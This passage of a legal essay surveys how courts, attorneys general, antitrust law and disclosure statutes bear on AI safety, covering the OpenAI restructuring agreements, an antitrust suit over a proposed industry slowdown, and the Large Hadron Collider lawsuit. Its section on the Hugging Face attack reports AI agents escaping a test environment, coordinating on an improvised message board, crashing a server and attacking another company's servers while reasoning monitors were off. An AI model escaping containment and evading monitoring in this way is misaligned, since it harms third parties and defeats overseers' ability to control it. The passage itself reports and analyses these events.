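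Of the possible remedies, unwinding the restructuring would arguably have done the most to make OpenAI's models safer. Not For Private Gain calls the present safeguards "notably weaker" than those of the original structure, which capped investors' profits. But the original structure did not prevent Altman's return in 2023. Unwinding would also have removed the new company's certificate of incorporation, which now requires directors to put safety before profit. Unless the judge had replaced that rule, a victory for Musk could have ended one of OpenAI's few legal duties about safety.

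Musk could not have obtained safety tests by adding them to the order he requested. An injunction should go no further than necessary to repair the wrong the plaintiff proved, and the wrong here was a broken promise about profit and openness. A plaintiff who wants a judge to order outside testing of new models has to prove that the company broke a promise about testing.

The winning side must normally also check that the company obeys, and return to the judge if it sees a violation. In *Epic Games v. Apple*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple in 2021 to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple allowed it but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on those purchases, and in April 2025 she held the company in contempt. Epic noticed the commission easily because Apple published its prices. Violations of an order about tests inside an AI laboratory would be much harder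 to see, and the plaintiff would probably need the judge to appoint a technical monitor.

### Taking away a head start

Trade-secret law allows a different kind of order, which can delay a product. Under the California act, a judge may bar a company from using what it took. If the secret later becomes public, the judge may keep the bar in place long enough to remove the commercial advantage the company gained by taking it. Lawyers call this a head-start injunction.

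In *Lamb-Weston v. McCain Foods* (1991), Lamb-Weston had developed a spiral blade for cutting curly fries, and McCain, a competitor, developed a similar one with a contractor who had worked on Lamb-Weston's. A federal judge barred McCain for eight months from selling fries made with its blade. The appeals court upheld the order, explaining that such an injunction protects the secret and removes any unfair head start.

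Apply this to an AI developer that steals a training method. With honest work, its next model would have been ready on 1 January 2028. With the stolen method, the model is ready on 1 July 2027. The head start is

1 January 2028 − 1 July 2027 = 6 months

so a judge might bar the developer from using the method until 1 January 2028, which puts it back where it would have been. If the case isn't decided until October 2027, the developer will argue that only three months of its advantage are left. The owner will reply that the developer has already enjoyed the first three, and that the six months should start with the order.

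In either case, the length of the delay depends on how much time the theft saved. The bar should last about two weeks if the stolen method saved two weeks on a model that can help people design a pathogen, but it could last two years if the method saved two years on a translation tool. The developer may also keep working with its own methods, and may release an equally dangerous model built without the stolen method.

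The owner of the secret can end the delay at any time by selling the developer a licence. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can also let the developer keep using the secret for a reasonable royalty if exceptional circumstances would make a ban unfair. A six-month delay could still be useful if regulators or safety researchers needed the time, but the owner can work on its own next model as fast as it can during those months.

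### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI was waiting for a decision from state attorneys general, which gave them leverage that Musk lacked in his negotiations with OpenAI. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general can therefore act for everyone, even though almost nobody has standing to sue over a risk that everyone shares.

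Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, started her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed the company, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The two also used the pending review to raise other safety problems. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they wrote to OpenAI's board about reports linking chatbots to suicides and said the company had to avoid doing harm before it could claim to benefit humanity.

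On 27 October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta's office, the California Department of Justice (2025). Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day on nearly the same conditions. Gonzalez Rogers kept both documents out of Musk's trial. The business became a public benefit corporation (PBC) under these terms:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to in California | Limits |
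|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | No definition of a safety or security issue |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the nonprofit, has an effective right to approve the PBC's safety actions, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The approval right follows OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI must give notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but needs no permission |
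| Control of the board | The nonprofit appoints and can remove the PBC's directors. The committee's chair and, within a year, at least one other director sit only on the nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board can decide to give up its controlling shares |
| Notice | 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its shares, or a move out of California | No veto for the attorney general |
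| Information | Quarterly meetings with the PBC's senior staff, meetings twice a year with members of the nonprofit's board, and a public report every year | OpenAI must provide "timely" information, but there is no fixed deadline for reporting an accident |
| Enforcement | The Superior Court in San Francisco decides disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone | No fine or other set penalty for a breach |

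The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than the balancing duty of an ordinary PBC's directors. If delaying a model by three months for extra tests would cost $2 billion in revenue, Anthropic's directors could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore it. They could still argue that the mission requires an early release because falling behind a less careful developer would be bad for humanity, and a judge would find that argument hard to reject.

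The notice period works through the threat of a lawsuit. If OpenAI's nonprofit wanted to give up control, Bonta would have 21 days to study the plan, at the nonprofit's expense, and to ask a judge to block it. He also reserved all his rights, and agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had told him everything material. If OpenAI had hidden something material, he could argue that he was free to challenge the restructuring.

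For any other breach of the memorandum of understanding, Bonta would have to sue and ask the court to make OpenAI comply. Enforcement would be faster under a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge adopts as an order, because a company that violates one is already in contempt of court.

### After the Hugging Face attack

The first hard test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain compiled the warning signs from OpenAI's accounts and press reports. Agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. The monitors that normally check a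 model's reasoning were not running on these tests.

OpenAI's directors were supposed to judge such matters by the mission alone, and the Safety and Security Committee was supposed to oversee how the company developed models. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the attack.

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the beginning of October (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 2 November that Jennings's office had served one too. A subpoena compels answers that the offices can only request at a quarterly meeting, so both evidently wanted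 more than OpenAI had volunteered.

On 16 November Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not charity law. The choice makes sense even if Bonta thinks OpenAI broke the agreement. To prove a breach of the rule on safety decisions, he would have to show what the directors considered when they made a decision, or that they had made one at all. An unfair competition claim can rest on what OpenAI told the public and what its agents did, and the statute provides penalties that the agreement lacks.

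Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to make OpenAI adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. These measures are closer to a safety standard than anything Musk asked for. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

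The civil penalties could be trivial or large. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gave the rate as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and noted that OpenAI itself had told Bonta's office of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing. If each of 80 occasions were one violation by both named defendants, the total would be

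80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which OpenAI would hardly notice. But judges can count every misleading statement separately. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over its advertising of pelvic mesh implants, penalties came to $302 million. For OpenAI, an order about testing would still matter more than the fine.

Bonta would also find it easier than Musk did to get an order before trial. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that judges should presume the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant when a public body seeks to enforce a law that expressly allows injunctions and will probably win. Florida's attorney general has already asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking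 attacks*.

OpenAI responded to Bonta's suit by saying it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. As of November, no court had ruled on Bonta's claims.

### Are the agreements too weak?

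Some critics wanted the attorneys general to secure more than promises. More than fifty organisations petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to halt the conversion, calculate the value of the nonprofit's assets, which they put at up to $300 billion, and have OpenAI transfer that value to independent charities, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus. The petition's remedy would have protected the money better than the agreement does, but it would have done little for safety, because the independent charities would have had no say over OpenAI's models.

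Announcing the result, Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured that charitable assets would serve their purpose and that safety would come first. Even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

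By September 2026, Not For Private Gain was more worried about whether anyone was using the powers the nonprofit had kept. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the PBC's board. In July, OpenAI had appointed two new directors to both boards. The safety committee consists of part-time directors, and the critics found no sign that it had its own staff. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, had testified at Musk's trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation.

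Kolter's testimony is the best evidence on the other side. He told the court that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. So the committee has real power to halt a release. That power was of little use in July because the agents escaped during testing, before any release. The committee can also demand safeguards earlier in a model's development, but only if someone tells it what is going wrong.

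Not For Private Gain also assessed the 20 main commitments. It rated five as met, eight as presumably met, one as partly met, and three as possibly broken, including the rule on safety decisions. For the other three, it was too early or too hard to tell. The critics are partisan, but their "presumably" is fair because almost all the evidence that would settle the matter is private. Two of the commitments, the second nonprofit-only director and the first annual report, fell due in late October 2026, so they are a good place to start when assessing OpenAI's compliance.

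Making promises enforceable can also lead a company to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's 2025 law on frontier AI and with European rules. OpenAI can face penalties in California if it violates the framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework omits several commitments in OpenAI's older, voluntary one, including a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities.

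The critics are right that the agreement depends too much on OpenAI's own directors, but it still achieved a good deal. Bonta and Jennings kept a nonprofit in control of OpenAI just after a federal judge had declined to stop the company's conversion, and they might have lost if they had gone to court. Bonta could now use his lawsuit to improve the terms. A consent judgment could require OpenAI to report every escape within a few days, pay for an outside monitor who reports to the court, and give the safety committee its own staff.

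The table compares these routes and the settlement of a shareholders' derivative suit, such as the settlement that added a director with safety expertise to Boeing's board.

| Route | What triggers it | What it can make a company do | Who monitors compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction | Likely success and likely irreparable harm, a favourable balance of hardship, and the public interest | Stop a specific act until trial | The plaintiff, who can ask the judge for a contempt ruling |
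| Final order in a charity suit | Proof that the charity misused its assets | Return money, remove leaders or reverse a transaction | The plaintiff or the attorney general, or a monitor if the judge appoints one |
| Head-start injunction | Proof of misappropriation and of the time it saved | Stop using the stolen method for about that long | The secret's owner, who can also end the delay by granting a licence |
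| Settlement of a derivative suit | A claim against directors that is strong enough to survive dismissal | Change the board or its reporting, if the company agrees | The company's own board, and shareholders who are willing to return to court |
| Agreement with an attorney general | A transaction that needs the attorney general's approval or silence | Keep whatever promises the company accepts, including limits on releasing models | The attorney general, mostly from information that the company supplies |
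| Suit by an attorney general | Evidence that the company broke a state law | Change how it tests and monitors models, pay penalties and give up profits | The attorney general and the court, with an outside monitor if the order provides for one |

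## Business law used against safety measures

Plaintiffs can also use business law against developers that try to be more careful. In September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued the leading developers, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. Developers have used trade-secret and free-speech arguments against laws that make them publish information about their models.

### Four subscribers against a slowdown

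On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He thought AI was speeding up its own development too fast for safety research to keep up, and he proposed three steps, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. First, outside evaluators would work inside each developer, which Anthropic promised to arrange whatever its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits. They might agree, for instance, that a model able to break into software on its own must pass certain tests before anyone develops it further. Third, governments would extend the limits to the rest of the world. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied in agreement the same day.

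Six days later the four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for Northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported their claim that progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" reduces the value of their subscriptions. Someone who pays every month for Claude or ChatGPT is paying partly for a product that keeps improving, so a slowdown would give them less for the same price.

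The plaintiffs say the coordination began before the essay, with an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* that employees of several developers signed on 28 July. Notebookcheck reported that it had 1,293 signatories within days, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to SmarterX, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

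The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object if a company slows down on its own for safety, or if it asks Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies control its safety. Rowley is therefore attacking coordination by appealing to the same fear of extinction that Amodei uses to justify it.

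So far the reported rulings concern only who stays in the case. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to have a private arbitrator decide the dispute. The users opposed both requests on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November, Mathur-Ashton reported that a federal judge in California had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from an antitrust class action over the AI platforms' collaboration. Her report does not mention the slowdown, but the parties and the dispute match, so the order almost certainly belongs to this case. The order doesn't decide whether the companies agreed to anything, or whether slowing down would be illegal.

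### Proving an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A plaintiff must prove an agreement, so a developer that delays a model without consulting its rivals does not violate section 1.

*Twombly*, the 2007 decision that requires federal complaints to be plausible, was a consumer class action of this kind. Telephone and internet customers accused the regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court ordered the suit dismissed because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. OpenAI could make the same argument about its pauses. The Hugging Face attack gave it sufficient reason to pause, and it stopped some training after the attack, weeks before Amodei's essay.

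The plaintiffs' best precedent is probably *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and demanded that they make cinemas showing their films later charge higher ticket prices. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had agreed, even without proof that they had discussed the plan with one another, because each knew it needed the others and took part in it. Amodei's essay was a similar invitation, and his rivals "endorsed variations within hours" (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

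But endorsing variations of an idea is very different from accepting terms. The distributors changed what they required of cinemas, while the reports of the complaint don't describe the four developers agreeing to limit computing power, set a release date or cancel a training run. A stronger complaint would identify a model that one developer had no good reason to hold back except that the others were doing the same.

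The July letter could help either side in an antitrust case. Employees, not companies, signed it, and they were asking the government for help. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has held that competitors don't violate the Sherman Act by lobbying together, even for laws that would restrict competition. But a judge may still admit such a letter to show motive. If slowing down alone would hurt a developer as much as the signatories said, several developers that slow down at once will look as if they had an understanding.

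Private contacts could be more damaging than anything the companies published. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks. Such work can be lawful, but if the suit reaches discovery, the plaintiffs will ask whether anyone discussed release dates. The suit looks premature on the facts reported so far, but it could become much stronger if the companies carry out the second step of Amodei's plan.

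### When safety is no defence

Suppose the four developers sign a contract that bars each of them from training a model above a certain size until an outside tester certifies that the model can't escape from its test environment. A court might or might not consider the danger of such a model, depending on which of two legal tests it applies.

Under the per se rule, judges treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of their purpose or effects. If a judge put the pause in this category, the subscribers would need to prove only the contract and their own losses. Amodei could not defend himself by explaining to a jury why he feared that rogue agents might take over the internet, because the judge would exclude that testimony as irrelevant, much as Gonzalez Rogers excluded the topic of extinction from Musk's trial.

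Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, which works in three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market.
2. The defendants show that it also has benefits for competition, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff shows that they could have achieved those benefits in a way that restricts competition less.

Even under this test, the developers might not be able to use safety as a defense, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that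 competition serves the public better than agreements between rivals, so a defendant can't argue that competition itself is the danger. Eight years later the court rejected a similar argument from dentists, who said their agreement to withhold X-rays from insurers protected the quality of care, as *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (2021) recounts.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a legal researcher who studies antitrust and AI, thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't parties to any transaction. Harm to outsiders doesn't distinguish AI from engineering, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. AI does differ in that the possible harm is larger and nobody could repair it afterwards, but the Supreme Court did not say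 that a sufficiently large danger would have changed the result.

The developers' lawyers would therefore have to describe safety as a feature that customers want. A business will pay more for an agent that doesn't attack other companies' servers, and may not buy one at all until it trusts the industry. Courts recognise this kind of benefit to competition under the rule of reason. But the argument is an odd way to defend a measure meant to prevent human extinction, and the plaintiffs would reply that each developer could make its own agent trustworthy and advertise it as such.

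The rule still has a good justification. The engineers had an obvious interest in believing that cheap competitors were dangerous, and the leading AI developers have a similar interest. A joint slowdown would reduce the cost of competing with one another, and a threshold they set could keep smaller companies out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", The Indian Express reported. If judges accepted safety as an excuse, they would have to decide in each case which competitors were sincere.

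Meanwhile the size of the possible damages discourages even agreements that a court might uphold. A successful antitrust plaintiff recovers three times the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 million subscribers each lose $1 a month for a year because their chatbots improve more slowly:

20 million × 12 × $1 = $240 million

3 × $240 million = $720 million

Each defendant is liable for the whole sum, and one that pays more than its share can't recover the difference from the others. Proving the $1 would be hard because an expert would have to estimate the value of models that nobody built, but a company's lawyers would still worry about the liability. The International Center for Law & Economics told federal officials that the main harm from such uncertainty is the loss of collaborations that never happen.

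### Coordination that the law allows

Antitrust law leaves room for much cooperation on safety. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal antitrust enforcement, said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats. A similar approach would let an AI developer warn its rivals about a trick that makes models explain how to build a weapon. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Discussing how fast to develop models or when to release them is much riskier legally.

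Rivals can also write common safety standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court recognised that private standards can benefit competition if experts set them on the merits, under procedures that keep out members with a financial interest in the result. But in that case, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, had filled a fire-safety association's annual meeting with their own recruits to vote down a plastic alternative. AI developers that agreed on how to test for dangerous abilities would be fairly safe from antitrust claims if outside experts ran the process and each company could decide for itself how to respond to the results.

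That freedom also makes the standards weak. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a stronger scheme. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the problem. Felstead compared several versions of this scheme and found that the legal risk rises with the level of commitment. The table extends his comparison to information sharing and common tests.

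| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Weakness as a safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses alone | Little or none, because there is no agreement | Its rivals can overtake it |
| Developers share threats and incident reports | Low, if they leave out prices, plans and release dates | Nobody has to slow down |
| Developers adopt common tests | Fairly low, if the process is open and each decides how to respond | A developer can fail a test and carry on |
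| Each developer contracts with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test can halt another's work | Depends on the auditor's access and independence |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement with checks and penalties | High, and possibly illegal per se | Binds only the companies that sign |
| A statute requires pauses at set thresholds | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

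The features that make a joint pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that developers made an agreement. A cautious developer can then only pause alone, and Felstead cited Anthropic's view that this would mostly change who is ahead.

Congress could solve this problem by requiring pauses or exempting them from antitrust law. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Koenig (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026). Huamani reported that Senator Josh Hawley had already said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption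 together. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for regulation or an exemption.

The president might also be able to use Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, an older power that lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence. It gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under the agreement. Federal officials used it in 2020 so that suppliers could coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it for an AI slowdown would require an administration that believes AI poses such a threat. President Donald Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

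Guidance from the antitrust agencies is easier to get but protects companies less. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began asking the public about a replacement in February 2026. A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the antitrust division, said that any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Neither guidelines nor a letter would stop subscribers from suing, although a judge might find the agencies' reasoning persuasive. Developers that want to coordinate would do well to get a letter first and to keep any discussion of release dates out of the plan.

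### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

Developers can also use business law to resist outside scrutiny. California's training-data law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. xAI has tried to overturn the law. Although the law mainly helps artists, authors and consumers, the challenge matters for AI safety because developers could make many of the same arguments against safety laws that require them to publish test results.

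xAI argued, among other things, that the law takes its trade secrets without paying for them. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be such property. Monsanto had given federal regulators data about its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing data submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality could be a taking, but that disclosing data submitted later was not, because Monsanto by then knew from the law what regulators might disclose and still applied for permission to sell its products.

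On that reasoning, a state could tell AI developers in advance that they must publish a model's test results if they sell it there. But in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts disclosure requirement as a taking, even though it applied to a deadly product. Cigarette makers had to give the state each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish to protect public health. A developer could cite that case against a law that required it to reveal how it trained a dangerous model. A law that required developers to report only the number of serious incidents would be much easier to defend, because that number reveals little about how the model works.

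xAI also argued that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. Courts usually allow a state to require purely factual, uncontroversial statements about a product, such as a list of ingredients, but apply stricter tests when a company must express an opinion on a disputed subject. Musk's social media company, X, won on this point in 2024. A federal appeals court found that California probably could not make it report how it defined and moderated hate speech and misinformation.

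A safety law might require developers to disclose both facts, such as how often a model left its test environment, and opinions, such as the probability that the model will cause a catastrophe. Experts disagree enormously about that probability, so a law that makes developers publish their own estimates is more open to a free-speech challenge than one that requires only facts. Legislators could reduce this legal risk by asking for test results and a description of what the developer did about them.

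xAI asked for a preliminary injunction against the training-data law and lost on 5 March 2026. The judge found that it had not shown it was likely to win, and criticised its reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The law stayed in force while the suit continued.

The criticism seems fair. A company that wants to prove a short summary would expose a secret has to say what the secret is, and xAI could have asked to do so under seal. The order is still a narrow victory for disclosure, because a developer could still return with a particular dataset, a reason competitors would value knowing about it, and evidence that it had kept the information confidential.

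### Redactions in safety laws

California's 2025 law on frontier AI avoids much of the conflict between safety disclosure and trade secrets. A developer that publishes its safety framework or a report on a new model may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

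Suppose a test finds that a model can guide a novice through nine of the twelve steps in making a pathogen, and retraining reduces the number to four. The developer has a strong public-safety reason to hide which steps the model can explain, and the retraining method may be a trade secret. Hiding the numbers nine and four is harder to justify unless a competitor could learn something valuable from them, because embarrassment doesn't make information a trade secret. But the developer initially decides what to redact, and readers can't tell whether a redaction hides the steps, the retraining method, or the numbers.

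The state's attorney general can investigate, demand the full text and seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law lets some employees sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can enforce its publication rules. Reports of critical incidents go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public-records requests. Someone suing the developer on other grounds might get the unredacted report in discovery, probably under a protective order.

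The right to redact makes the law easier to defend in court, because a developer has little basis to claim that the state took its secrets if it was free to redact them. Redaction also protects the public in some cases, since a detailed account of a model's security would help anyone who wanted to steal the model. But outside researchers can't check a safety claim if the developer has redacted the method behind it.

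The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, struck a better balance between trade secrecy and oversight. Developers could redact trade secrets from the safety protocol they published, but the state's attorney general could see it with only the redactions that federal law required. A regulator with that access can compare what a developer hid with its stated reason, without waiting for an accident or a lawsuit. The legislature has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so this provision may have changed.

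## Cases that put the danger itself before a court

Evidence about extinction stayed out of the business cases mainly because no claim required it. Plaintiffs who sue over the danger itself avoid that problem, but those who have tried, first over a particle accelerator and more recently over AI, have met other obstacles.

### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), months before it started up. The LHC is a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border in which physicists smash subatomic particles together. CERN, a European intergovernmental laboratory, built and runs it. According to the court's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the plaintiffs feared that a lump of exotic matter called a strangelet might convert the whole planet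 into more of itself, that a microscopic black hole might swallow the planet, or that a particle called a magnetic monopole might set off a chain reaction.

The two men needed to show that somebody had broken a US law, and they chose the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" before taking them. Judge Helen Gillmor found that the United States had contributed $531 million of the LHC's total cost of $5.84 billion. This was less than 10 percent, a share that earlier courts had considered too small. The US also had no vote on CERN's council. She held that the LHC was not a major federal action and dismissed the case in September 2008, without deciding whether the collider could destroy the Earth. She wrote that the act was not meant to bring the scientists' debate into federal court and that such disagreements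 belonged to the political process.

The suit concerned a possible end of the world, but it failed because of a funding percentage. Winning would have achieved little anyway, because the act requires agencies to study a danger but not to avoid it.

Wagner appealed. Tan recounted that the government had argued he had no injury personal to him, since the LHC could harm him only by destroying the entire world. A group of physicists, including two Nobel prize winners, made much the same argument in a brief by the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) and added that the project would continue without American money.

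In August 2010, the Ninth Circuit appeal court ruled against Wagner for somewhat different reasons in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al*. Three judges held that he lacked standing because he had shown only a speculative fear, not a "credible threat of harm". He had also sued the wrong party, because CERN controlled the collider. He had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, and an order against the US agencies could not have prevented the harm he feared.

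The judges faulted Wagner's evidence and his choice of defendant, not the fact that everyone shared the danger he alleged. A plaintiff suing over AI could offer better evidence and choose a better defendant. CERN's safety review had found "no basis for any concerns", whereas the heads of several AI developers have said that the technology might kill everyone. The developers also control their own models and have offices in California. The plaintiff would still have to show that the harm is imminent, and a chief executive's remark about the distant future wouldn't be enough. The ruling is not binding precedent, but it's a fair guide to how federal judges are likely to react.

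### How a judge could assess a doomsday claim

The law professor Eric Johnson worried that courts would always find a way to avoid such cases. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he asked what a judge should do if a court did hear one. The first problem is whether a judge can order someone to stop being careless before anyone is hurt. Courts seldom do, partly because a careless act may never injure anyone and partly because police and regulators usually deal with the danger first.

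But Johnson found exceptions. Judges routinely issue precautionary orders against domestic violence and the theft of trade secrets. In *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946), a coal company in Kentucky wanted to remove the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above a railway. The trial judge thought a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train and refused to stop the work. The appeal court reversed him, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

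That sentence is the best authority for anyone seeking an injunction against a small chance of disaster. But it's eighty years old and hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's later requirement that irreparable harm be likely. The railway also had an advantage, because although the experts disagreed about the danger, even the trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip.

Johnson then showed why the usual legal tests fail. A judge can't work through the physics, and the only conclusive experiment might destroy the world. Asking whether most physicists accept a theory doesn't help either if most of them want the experiment to go ahead.

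Cost-benefit analysis fares no better. If the price of a risk is its probability times the loss, and the loss of the Earth is infinite, then a probability of one in a trillion gives an infinite price, while a probability of zero gives a price of zero. A physicist who says there is no significant risk could mean either. Richard Posner, a federal judge, had tried finite numbers for an American accelerator. He took its benefits over ten years, subtracted its costs, and then subtracted a one-in-a-million chance of losing $500 trillion, his discounted value for the human race:

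$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (0.000001 × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

On those figures, the accelerator wasn't worth running. Johnson changed the benefits a little and valued each life at $35,000 instead of $50,000:

$3.0 billion − $1.7 billion − (0.000001 × $180 trillion) ≈ $1.1 billion

It now looked like an excellent investment. Neither answer deserves much trust, because Posner admittedly chose one of his figures arbitrarily.

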